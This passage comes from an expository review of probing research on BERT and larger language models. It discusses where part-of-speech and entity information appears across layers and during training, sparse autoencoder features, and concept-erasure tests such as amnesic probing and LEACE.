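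One of their examples turns on that distinction. The sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", in lower case because these BERT models ignore capitals. It is about baseball, so *toronto* means the team. Tenney and colleagues trained separate probes for entity types and semantic roles and compared their predictions at each depth of BERT-base:

1. In the lower layers, the entity probe prefers the geo-political type, which would be right for the city.
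2. The semantic-role probe settles on *toronto* as the thing that someone smoked, meaning the side that lost.
3. The entity probe then switches to organisation, the correct type for a team.

In another example, *china today* is the name of a television network. In the lower layers, the probes label *today* as a common noun and a date. In higher layers, the tag changes to proper noun and the entity type to organisation, and then the semantic role changes from the time of the event to its agent. In the baseball sentence, by contrast, the role changed before the entity type.

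Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can revise a low-level decision based on a higher-level one. Their examples are suggestive, but they only show one probe's prediction changing after another's, in sentences selected for their ambiguity. With each layer, the vector at *toronto* can include information from more of the sentence, and words like *playoffs* and *hits* could have changed both predictions independently. Testing whether the semantic role led to the new entity type would require altering the role information and checking whether the type changed.

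### Objections to the order

The tasks in this ranking differ in how far apart the relevant words can be, as well as in the kind of label. A dependency can link two words at opposite ends of a sentence, while a name is usually a few neighbouring words. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) investigated the effect of this "context length", the distance from the first to the last word of the spans in an example. Including examples with longer distances raised the expected layer for dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations.

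Differences in example length can reverse which of two tasks a probe appears to resolve at an earlier layer. When Slobodkin and colleagues compared examples of similar length, dependencies always had a lower expected layer than entity types. The order reversed when they used only short examples for entity types and only long ones for dependencies. Suppose, in round numbers, that the probe resolves short and long dependencies at layers 3 and 5, and short and long entities at layers 4 and 6. Dependencies come first at either length, but a dataset of short entities and long dependencies gives 4 for entities and 5 for dependencies.

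Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different orders for seven tasks by changing the mix of lengths. That is a small fraction of the 5,040 possible orders, so some pairs of tasks keep their order whatever the mix. Still, this variation leaves little reason to give entity types a fixed place in a pipeline. POS tagging was not among the seven tasks. It may come first in BERT because its examples are always single words, not because grammar has to come before meaning.

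Context length is a crude measure of how much context a label needs. For example, *Toronto* is one word, but its type in the baseball sentence depends on other words.

The mixing weights have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the length of the vectors. If the vectors at one layer are a tenth as long as those at another, a probe has to give that layer ten times the weight for it to contribute equally. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, found that the layer-0 vectors in XLNet, a model related to BERT, are far shorter than those at other layers. Other researchers had concluded from a large weight on layer 0 that XLNet relies heavily on its word vectors for coreference, but the weight may only make up for the vectors' short length. BERT's vectors are about equally long at every layer, so the objection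 is less serious for the original results.

To avoid the problem, Fayyaz and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer and measured description length. They tested BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA on five tasks, which included entity types but not POS tags. In all three models, the labels were easiest to encode in the middle layers and became harder towards the last layer. Compared with BERT, the information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. But at each model's best layer, the probes compressed the entity-type labels by similar factors, 16.9 for BERT and ELECTRA and 15.5 for XLNet.

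Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that training tasks explain why entity type is easiest to read at different depths in different models. BERT and XLNet predict particular words from their top layers, which may force out some of the more general information there. ELECTRA classifies each word in a text as original or replaced, which depends more on context.

The information for even a single task may be spread over several layers. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) trained a POS probe on each of the 13 layers of a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT. All 26 probes correctly tagged the same 85% of the test words, so they studied the other 1,720 words, which at least one probe got wrong.

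On these harder words, tagging of closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, improved for about six layers and then leveled off. Tagging improved quickly for nouns and proper nouns and more slowly for verbs, but got worse again for adjectives and adverbs in the later layers. Probes on the lower half of the models more often confused proper nouns with pronouns or auxiliary verbs, while those on the upper half more often confused nouns with adjectives. An average over all tags peaks somewhere between layers 5 and 9 but doesn't show these differences between tags.

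De Vries and colleagues found roughly the same overall order of tasks as in English, with multilingual BERT's peaks at earlier layers than the Dutch model's. *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction* (Aoyama and Schneider, 2022) reproduced the layer-wise pattern from BERT's own word predictions at each layer, so the pattern isn't just a side effect of training probes. These results suggest that labels which depend on nearby words tend to become readable in lower layers. They don't establish that BERT tags a sentence, parses it and then interprets it, or identify the layer where removing the tag information would do most harm.

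### Where to probe larger models

The idea of a pipeline has carried over to larger models. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes syntax followed by meaning as the emerging consensus, and partly confirms it with geometric methods. But the details may vary from model to model. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish idioms from ordinary sentences in two models with a billion parameters each. Accuracy was highest in the upper layers of Llama 3.2, but in Gemma 3 it was highest at layer 0 and fell almost to chance by the last layer. The study used only 40 sentences, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a layer that works in one model will work in another.

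Researchers also have to choose where within a layer to take the vector. A Transformer layer first rescales its input (normalisation), then combines information from different tokens (attention) and adds the result to the running vector. It then normalises again, passes the result through a small feedforward network and adds the output to the running vector. Researchers usually probe the vector after this second addition.

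Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, compared eight points within every layer of nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. The best point was usually the second normalisation in a layer 50% to 70% of the way up the model. The table shows accuracy for three of the models.

| Where the probe reads | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
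|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the last layer | 57.6 | 59.9 | 61.5 |
| Output of the layer at 60% depth | 58.3 | 61.3 | 62.6 |
| Second normalisation at 60% depth | 61.1 | 62.3 | 64.2 |

Across the nine models, moving down to 60% depth improved accuracy by an average of only 0.5 points, while taking the vector from the second normalisation at that depth improved it by 2.4. This is 86% of the largest gain Odonnat and colleagues found by trying every layer and point.

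These results may not apply to POS tags or names. All 24 tasks involved classifying whole texts, and the probe received the average of all the vectors in a text. Averaging loses the information about which word is the noun and which is the verb, so the best point in the model for recognising a text's topic or sentiment may not be the best for tagging its words. The results are still useful for work on tags because they show that comparing layers can miss a better vector inside one of them.

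### How much pretraining text tags require

Models don't seem to need much pretraining text before probes can recover tags from their representations. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) ran the edge-probing tasks on twelve RoBERTa models, three each trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the standard RoBERTa-base, trained on about 30 billion words, and versions with random weights. For each task, they rescaled the scores so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1, then fitted a smooth curve.

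Syntactic tasks, including POS tagging, achieved 90% of their possible improvement with about 10 million words of pretraining data. Semantic tasks, including entity typing, improved a little later and were still improving slightly after 100 million words. Performance on a commonsense test, in which the probe had to work out what a pronoun refers to, improved mainly between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a human learner receives 10 million to 100 million words of input.

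The estimate of 10 million is approximate because it comes from a curve through widely spaced points, but the raw scores in *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023) support the general conclusion. A BERT model trained on 100 million words scored 97.9 on POS tags and 95.9 on entities, compared with 69.9 and 73.2 for a model with random weights. The original BERT-base, trained on 3.3 billion words, scored 96.7 and 96.2 in the first edge-probing study. The two sets of scores may not be directly comparable, but they provide no evidence that the extra 3.2 billion words made tags much easier to extract from the model.

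Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on five harder tests of language understanding, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Scores on most of these tests improved fastest with more than 1 billion words of pretraining data, and nearly all were still improving at 30 billion. Little of what RoBERTa gains between 100 million and 30 billion words can be information about parts of speech, so readable tags may be necessary for good performance on such tests but are far from sufficient.

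### When the information appears during training

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) investigated when models learn tags during training, using saved copies of five BERT models that differ in their random starting weights. The public copies begin at step 20,000 of 2 million, when many probe scores were already close to their final values, so the researchers retrained the beginning and saved 29 more copies of each model. They probed 290 copies in total for nine kinds of information.

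The F1 score for POS tags reached 90% of its final value within about 10,000 steps, or 0.5% of training. Scores for dependencies and coreference rose fastest in the same period but took around 100,000 steps to level off. Named-entity scores were still improving after that. Probes could identify a text's topic as early as its parts of speech, which doesn't fit a simple rule that models learn grammar first.

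Progress on names may be slow partly because Müller-Eberstein and colleagues scored it with macro F1, which averages over the entity types and gives rare ones, such as laws and languages, as much weight as people and places. A model needs more text to see enough examples of a rare type. They attribute most of the later improvement to knowledge about the world. This is plausible for names, since a model can't tell from grammar or spelling that *Toronto* can be a baseball team.

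Two other studies tracked probe scores during the training of models related to BERT. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021), POS probes on RoBERTa scored highest after 30 to 60 passes through the training data, while entity probes kept improving. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020) found that in ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, scores for POS tags, phrase types, coreference and semantic roles rose together, and semantic role scores even fell slightly after about 150,000 steps. This is evidence against the idea that models generally learn syntax before meaning. The comparison did not include entity types, so it doesn't contradict the finding that names take longer to learn than parts of speech.

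Zhang and colleagues' grammar tests suggest a reason for the difference. Models learned agreement, as between a subject and its verb, from 1 to 10 million words of text, but needed up to 100 million for questions and relative clauses that link distant words. Zhang and colleagues point out that agreement is more local and far more common. Parts of speech have the same advantages over names. Every word has a part of speech, which can usually be identified from the neighbouring words, whereas names are rarer and new ones keep appearing. This could be enough to explain why part-of-speech information appears in earlier layers, and earlier in training, than information about names.

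### Sparse features for parts of speech

Each layer's vector has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and the tag information isn't in the same place among them in every model. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured the angle between the sets of directions that their probes used, where 0° means the same directions and 90° means unrelated ones. The angles were over 80° between equally trained models that differed only in their random starting weights. A search for POS features therefore has to be repeated for each model.

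Single coordinates seldom have a clear meaning, partly because a model can represent more distinctions than it has coordinates. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these distinctions. It is a small network that rewrites a vector $h$ as a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from the list:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + c$$

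TopK keeps the largest few numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offsets $b$ and $c$ to bring $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$. Each position in the list is a feature, and a feature is active on a word if its number for that word isn't zero. Since only a few features can be active at once, researchers hope that each will correspond to one recognisable property. Training uses no tags, so a feature active on all nouns and nothing else would be good evidence that the model itself treats nouns as a category.

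Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for such features in Llama-3-8B. They used an existing autoencoder that turns the 4,096 numbers of each vector into 131,072 features. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Run a tagged English corpus of about 250,000 words, GUM, through the model, and compute the features at layer 30, close to the output.
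2. For each of the 17 universal POS tags, train a linear probe to separate words with that tag from all other words, with a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero.
3. Rank the features by their weight in the probe, and keep the shortest list from the top that has at least one active feature on 95% of the tag's words.
4. Merge the 17 lists and train a single probe to predict all the tags from the merged list.

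The merged list had 498 features, and 12% of them served more than one tag. A probe that used only these features tagged 87% of the words correctly in cross-validation and 89% on separate test data, about as well as a probe with all the features. When Bondielli and colleagues replaced half of the 498 with random features, accuracy fell to 69%, and when they replaced all of them, it fell below 25%.

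No tag had a single feature of its own. The number required varied widely:

| Tag | Features in its list |
|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 4 |
| Determiner | 11 |
| Preposition | 16 |
| Noun | 34 |
| Verb | 52 |
| Proper noun | 60 |
| Adjective | 81 |

English has only a handful of coordinating conjunctions, so a few features that each respond to one word, such as *and* or *but*, would cover nearly all of them. The short lists therefore need not mean that Llama represents conjunctions more neatly than adjectives. Bondielli and colleagues accept this, and interpret the list lengths mainly as a measure of how many different forms each category has.

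The features are also much less specific than the lists suggest. A list qualifies if it has an active feature on most words with the tag, even if it also has one on many other words. On a set of simple sentences such as *I see the dog*, the lists had active features for 94% of the tags present. But if any active feature counts as a prediction of its tag, only 19% of the predictions were right. Words like *drink*, which can be a noun or a verb, activated features from both lists.

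Several features evidently marked the first token rather than a part of speech. They had seemed to mark the pronoun *I* at the start of a sentence, but when Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front, the activity moved to the number.

Depth had little effect on the size of the merged list or on how well a probe could predict the tags from it. The list had 530 features at layer 2, 501 at layer 15 and 498 at layer 30, and the probe's macro F1 was 0.77, 0.79 and 0.81 respectively. The features were more specific in the two later layers, with an average score of 0.15 at layer 2, 0.32 at layer 15 and 0.27 at layer 30, where 1 means that a list is active only on its own tag and 0.06 is chance. The middle of the model therefore seems to separate the categories better than the early layers do.

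### What the layer-0 score means

Bondielli and colleagues compared the sparse features with the original vectors at layer 30 and at layer 0. They also ran a control task in which they gave every word type a random tag.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Original vectors, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Word vectors, layer 0 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
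| Sparse features, random tags | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the 34-point gap between real and random tags that word identity plays only a minor role. This is hard to accept because layer 0, a lexical baseline, scores 88%, the same as the sparse features from 30 layers higher. BERT's subword vectors reached a similar 89% at layer 0.

Both results make sense if we separate two meanings of "lexical". A probe could memorise an arbitrary tag for each word, but the control task shows that it can do this only to a limited extent. The vectors could also already group words by their usual category, with *dog* near *cat* and *walk* near *run*. A probe can learn this grouping from some words and apply it to others, so it does far better on real tags than on random ones without any information about the sentence, and layer 0 can supply the grouping it needs.

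The sparse features clearly reflect grammatical categories, but their overall accuracy doesn't show that they reflect a word's category in its particular sentence. They may still do so to some degree, because two probes with equal accuracy can make different mistakes, and the features could have gained some context while losing some information about the word, as ELMo's second layer seems to have done. Scoring only ambiguous words such as *back*, or conditional probing with the layer-0 vectors, could test this.

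A probe on the original layer 30 vectors scores 92%, making a third fewer errors than one at layer 0. For BERT-large in edge probing, the reduction was about three quarters. The comparison is rough because the corpora, tags and probes differ, but a smaller gain is likely for Llama. Llama processes text only from left to right, and Bondielli and colleagues represented each word by its first subword, whose vector can't reflect even the rest of the word. The autoencoder seems to lose most of Llama's gain, since scores drop back to 88% when the probe uses its features.

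The nearest comparable work on names is *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which tracks sparse features across saved copies of a language model. One feature responds to names of several words, including places and other proper nouns. The study estimates each feature's effect on the model's predictions at three points in training, as a share of the total across all three. For this feature, the shares were 8% at 1 billion tokens, 15% at 4 billion and 77% at 286 billion. The features that mattered most in the two earlier copies responded mainly to simpler patterns, such as plural nouns ending in *-ists*. The late rise agrees with the probing results for names, but the feature doesn't distinguish between people, places and organisations.

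## Whether models use tag information, tested by removing it

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which probes could read a property that was useless to the network. The experiment used small networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a large set of sentence pairs, Ravichander and colleagues kept those in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network trained on them choose an answer. They made a similar set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs. The table gives probe accuracy for one network design, where guessing would give 50%.

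| Property | GloVe vectors, ordinary pairs | GloVe vectors, property constant | Random vectors, ordinary pairs | Random vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The scores hardly depend on whether the property could help in training. Much of the information came from the GloVe word vectors that the networks started with, since accuracy is 10 to 20 points lower, though still well above 50%, for networks that started with random vectors.

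Ravichander and colleagues found a similar result with an artificial task. They trained a network to decide whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s begin with the same letter, and inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it from the network's vectors far more often than chance. Networks with shorter vectors kept less of this information.

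Almost anything about a word might help a language model predict text, so parts of speech are more likely to be useful to BERT than tense was to a network trained only on past-tense text.

### Erasing a property and giving it back

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a test of whether a model uses a property, and applied it to BERT-base. It has four steps:

1. Use linear probes to find the directions in BERT's last-layer vectors that carry the property, and remove them.
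2. Pass the changed vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words, and measure how much accuracy falls.
3. Remove the same number of random directions instead. If this does as much damage, the experiment provides no evidence that BERT uses the property.
4. Attach the correct tag to each changed vector, retrain the word-prediction layer, and check whether accuracy recovers.

The last step, the restoration test, checks whether the first step removed something important besides the tags, which the random control can't detect.

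### Nullspace projection on four words

To remove the directions, Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed mainly to remove gender information from word vectors. A probe that separates two classes scores each vector $h$ by its product with a direction $w$. Projection subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $w$:

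$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

The new vector always has $w\cdot h' = 0$, so the probe gives every word the same score and can no longer tell them apart. The vectors with a score of zero make up the probe's nullspace, which gives the method its name.

This invented example has two nouns and two verbs. Each vector also encodes the word's grammatical number, because the first coordinate is larger than the second for singular words and smaller for plural ones.

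| Word | Vector | Remove (1, 1) | Remove (1, 0) | Remove (1, 0), then (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| *dogs* | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| *runs* | (−1, −3) | (1, −1) | (0, −3) | (0, 0) |
| *run* | (−3, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

A probe with direction (1, 1) adds the two coordinates, which gives 4 for the nouns and −4 for the verbs. After projection, *dog* has the same vector as *runs*, and *dogs* has the same vector as *run*. No probe can now distinguish the nouns from the verbs, but singular and plural words still have different vectors.

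A probe with direction (1, 0) also separates the original nouns and verbs perfectly. But removing that direction leaves the second coordinate, which is positive for nouns and negative for verbs, so a new probe can still separate them. Removing the second direction as well destroys all the remaining information, including grammatical number.

One round of projection is seldom enough for real vectors, which have hundreds of coordinates. Ravfogel and colleagues keep training new probes and removing their directions until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues removed 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions this way to erase twelve coarse POS tags.

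### What BERT lost

In the first experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. BERT's accuracy was 94% before any change, so the experiment mostly tests how well it can reproduce a word from its input. The last three columns of the table give word accuracy after each change.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Random directions removed | Property erased | Tags restored |
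|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse POS tag | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Fine POS tag | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

Erasing coarse POS tags lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for erasing random directions. Erasing entity types lowered it by 11 points, compared with about 1. Only 14% of the words in that corpus belong to names, so either BERT could no longer reproduce most names or the erasure also damaged its predictions of ordinary words.

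Erasing phrase boundaries, by contrast, slightly improved word accuracy, even though probes could find them fairly well. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to BERT (a rank correlation of 0.085). Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that BERT's last layer doesn't necessarily use everything a probe can read from it.

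The restored scores overstate the recovery, because supplying the correct tags and retraining help even when nothing has been erased. Elazar and colleagues measured a gain of 3 to 4 points in that case, so a full recovery would be about 97 or 98%, not 94%. By that standard, BERT recovers fully for coarse tags and nearly so for entity types, but not for fine tags or dependencies. Recovery means that the tag is enough to make up for the damage, but the erasure may still have removed other information that the retrained layer does not need once it has the tag.

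Hiding the word makes the experiment closer to BERT's training task. BERT then predicted 57.0% of words correctly. Removing coarse POS information lowered this to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it to 54.6%. Removing entity-type information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 48.4%, compared with 56.9% for the random control. Removing phrase boundaries now lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Restoring the coarse tags raised accuracy to 66.5%, well above the original 57.0%, because the correct tag is a new clue to a hidden word.

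The losses also varied a lot between parts of speech:

| Tag of the hidden word | Accuracy before | Accuracy without coarse tags |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.0 | 4.3 |
| Particle | 96.4 | 18.7 |
| Determiner | 82.3 | 16.6 |
| Pronoun | 70.3 | 33.2 |
| Verb | 46.7 | 35.0 |
| Noun | 42.9 | 34.3 |

English has few determiners, so knowing that the missing word is one almost identifies it, while knowing that it is a noun still leaves thousands of candidates. After the tag information was removed, BERT often predicted nouns and verbs where function words belonged, such as *rotate* in place of *and*. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of predictions that a tagger labelled as nouns or verbs rose from 200 to 3,982.

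### Mean projection and LEACE

Removing hundreds of directions is a crude way to erase twelve tags. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed mean projection, which takes its directions from averages instead of trained probes. For each tag, it removes the direction that runs from the average of all other words to the average of the words with that tag. In the four-word example, the nouns average (2, 2) and the verbs average (−2, −2). The difference is (4, 4), which points the same way as (1, 1), so one projection removes the category and keeps the number. In tests on gender, one projection blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection and changed the similarities between other words less.

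Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that the averages are all that matters to a linear probe. Such probes can do no better than ignoring the vectors if, and only if, every tag has the same average vector:

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid Z = z] = \mathbb{E}[h] \quad \text{for every tag } z$$

One direction of the proof starts from the fact that a linear probe's average score over all nouns equals its score for the nouns' average vector, and the same holds for every other tag. Because the usual loss functions are convex, the probe's loss is at least as high as it would be if every word had its tag's average vector. If all these averages are equal, the probe's input would then be the same for every word, and its predictions could only reflect how common the tags are.

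Many changes to the vectors would make the averages equal. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", makes the one that moves the vectors the least, measured by the average squared distance:

$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h])$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part related to the tags, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original vector. With 18 coarse tags, it reduced the dimension of BERT's vectors by 17. Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds of nullspace projection on the same vectors, which removed 360 dimensions but left a little tag information.

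### Repeating the test with better methods

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on BERT with all three methods. These are their results with the word visible, where accuracy was again 94.1% before any change:

| Tags and method | Directions removed | Random directions removed | Tags erased |
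|---|---|---|---|
| Fine POS, nullspace projection | 765 | 4.9 | 14.6 |
| Fine POS, mean projection | 45 | 93.9 | 65.4 |
| Fine POS, LEACE | 45 | 94.0 | 71.0 |
| Coarse POS, nullspace projection | 240 | 90.2 | 73.0 |
| Coarse POS, mean projection | 12 | 94.1 | 86.9 |
| Coarse POS, LEACE | 12 | 94.0 | 90.2 |

For fine tags, nullspace projection had easily passed the random control in the 2020 experiment, but now it failed because removing random directions did more damage than removing the tags. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in training the probes, which affect how many rounds the method needs. The control also seems unfair when so many directions are removed. Removing 765 random directions leaves almost nothing of a vector with 768 numbers, while the directions that nullspace projection found overlapped and reduced the rank of the data by only 617.

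The results are much clearer with mean projection and LEACE. Removing 45 random directions has almost no effect, while removing the fine tags lowers accuracy by 29 points with mean projection and 23 with LEACE. The restoration test also supports using these methods, since restoring the correct fine tags brought accuracy to 96.8% with both, compared with 92.2% with nullspace projection.

For coarse tags, the loss is about 7 points with mean projection and 4 with LEACE, compared with 32 with nullspace projection in the 2020 experiment. The newer methods erased at least as much tag information, since linear probes for coarse tags scored 24% after mean projection and 26% after LEACE, compared with 34% after nullspace projection. Most of the 32-point loss therefore probably came from other information that nullspace projection removed along with the tags.

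Coarse tags matter more when the word is hidden. Removing them with LEACE lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 50.4%, a loss of about one correct prediction in nine, compared with one in 24 when the word was visible. Removing fine tags again had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 37.6%.

It makes sense that fine tags would matter more, because they distinguish *dog* from *dogs* and *walk* from *walked*. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, tested such distinctions in BERT's last layer, where they found four dimensions that distinguish types of noun and three that distinguish types of verb. They then hid the subject or the verb in sentences like *The author that the senators hurt is okay* and removed one set of dimensions from the vector at the gap.

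Without the noun dimensions, BERT was worse at choosing between *author* and *authors*, but about as good as before at choosing the verb form. Removing the verb dimensions made it worse at choosing the verb form but had little effect on its choice of noun form. BERT still gave nearly as much probability to the right part of speech, with the total for nouns in the subject position falling only from 0.85 to 0.82 without the noun dimensions, and the total for verbs from 0.54 to 0.50 without the verb dimensions. The experiment used only 39 sentences, each in four versions, but general damage to the vectors would be unlikely to produce such specific effects.

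Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest entity types because they couldn't get the data. They also expected little from a retest because they considered the original result unclear. That seems too pessimistic, since erasing entity types had lowered BERT's score by 11 points, 9 more than the random control did. But the evidence that BERT uses entity types when predicting words comes from the older method. If a retest shrank the 11-point loss in the same proportion as it did for coarse POS tags, only about 1 to 2.5 points would remain.

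### Erasure from one layer

The erasures so far were all in BERT's last layer, but Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from one earlier layer at a time and let the remaining layers run as usual. With the word visible, erasing at layer 11 of 12 caused the largest losses, 41 points for coarse POS tags and 31 for entity types. With the word hidden, POS tags mattered most around layer 3 and in layer 12, and entity types mattered most in layer 4.

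Belrose and colleagues repeated the POS experiment with the word visible. Removing POS information with LEACE had only mild effects before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, although POS probes do best in earlier layers. With nullspace projection, the largest effect was at layer 6. The agreement between LEACE and the 2020 result makes layer 11 more credible, but nullspace projection can't be relied on to find the most important layer.

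When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 points. After erasure from a higher layer, they lost 17 to 46. Early erasure does less damage because more layers remain to recompute the tag from the word itself, which the erasure leaves largely intact. Erasure from a single layer therefore measures how hard the information is to replace at that point, and these results don't show that BERT only starts using parts of speech near the top. BERT could use the tags in layer 4 and show almost no loss because layer 5 restores them.

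The tag is harder to recover when the word is hidden. After tag information was erased from layer 2, probes on the later layers reached only 33 to 42% accuracy. BERT has to infer a hidden word's tag from the context, and it may do much of this in the early layers.

### Erasure from every layer

Belrose and colleagues erased tag information at every layer to stop later layers from rebuilding it. They fitted LEACE to the first layer's input, applied it, ran the changed vectors through that layer, and repeated the process for each later layer. They had to go in order because each erasure changes the inputs to later layers.

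They did this for universal POS tags assigned by an automatic tagger, in two families of left-to-right models. The table gives the models' loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss for a predictor that uses how common each token is but ignores the context.

| Model | Unchanged | Random directions removed | POS tags erased | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
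| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

These effects are large. A five-letter word and a space take up six bytes, so LLaMA 7B's loss on them rises from about 4 bits to more than 10. The probability it gives the correct word therefore falls from 1 in 18 to 1 in 1,300.

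Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded POS information. The result is strong evidence that the erased directions are important, but it doesn't show that the whole increase in prediction error comes from losing POS information. With this information erased, Pythia 12B predicts text worse than a table of token frequencies does. A model that had lost only grammatical categories should still be able to use word frequency and topic to predict text, so the erasure must have disrupted Pythia's other computations as well.

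One possible reason is that each layer receives vectors unlike any that occurred in training. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three other methods of editing a model's vectors and found that all three produce unnatural vectors. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also trigger computations that ordinary text never would. When information is erased at every layer, such errors can build up across dozens of layers.

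The random control doesn't rule this out. A few random directions in a vector of several thousand numbers usually have little effect on the model's predictions, whereas the directions that separate nouns from determiners probably affect many of them. A stricter control would remove directions that affect predictions just as much but have little to do with parts of speech.

The result also depends heavily on the removal method. Belrose and colleagues tried an older one, spectral attribute removal, which also blocks linear probes but doesn't adjust for correlations between features. It raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24, and about 1.5 bits of that increase were avoidable damage. LEACE makes the smallest change at each layer, but even that change might do some damage.

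Erasing POS information from one layer probably understates how much a model uses it, because later layers can rebuild it. Erasing it from every layer probably overstates how much the model uses it. The size of the gap between the two estimates is unknown. The one-layer experiments measured accuracy in BERT, often with the target word visible, while the all-layer experiments measured loss in models that had to predict the next token. Running both kinds of erasure on the same model would make the comparison much more useful.

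### Correlated and non-linear information

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) explain in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* why removing a probe's directions can be misleading. They prove that a probe may use a correlated feature even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy, because the extra feature can help it separate the hardest examples by a wider margin.

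Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the first coordinate of a vector represents a person's gender and the second represents their profession. A classifier predicts profession from the second coordinate alone, so it doesn't use gender. Removing the direction (1, 0) would erase gender, but if gender and profession are correlated, the direction a probe learns for gender may slant towards (1, 1). Removing (1, 1) turns the vector (3, 1) into (1, −1), which flips the sign of the second coordinate and changes the predicted profession. Accuracy drops, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the classifier had been using gender. They say amnesic probing has this weakness.

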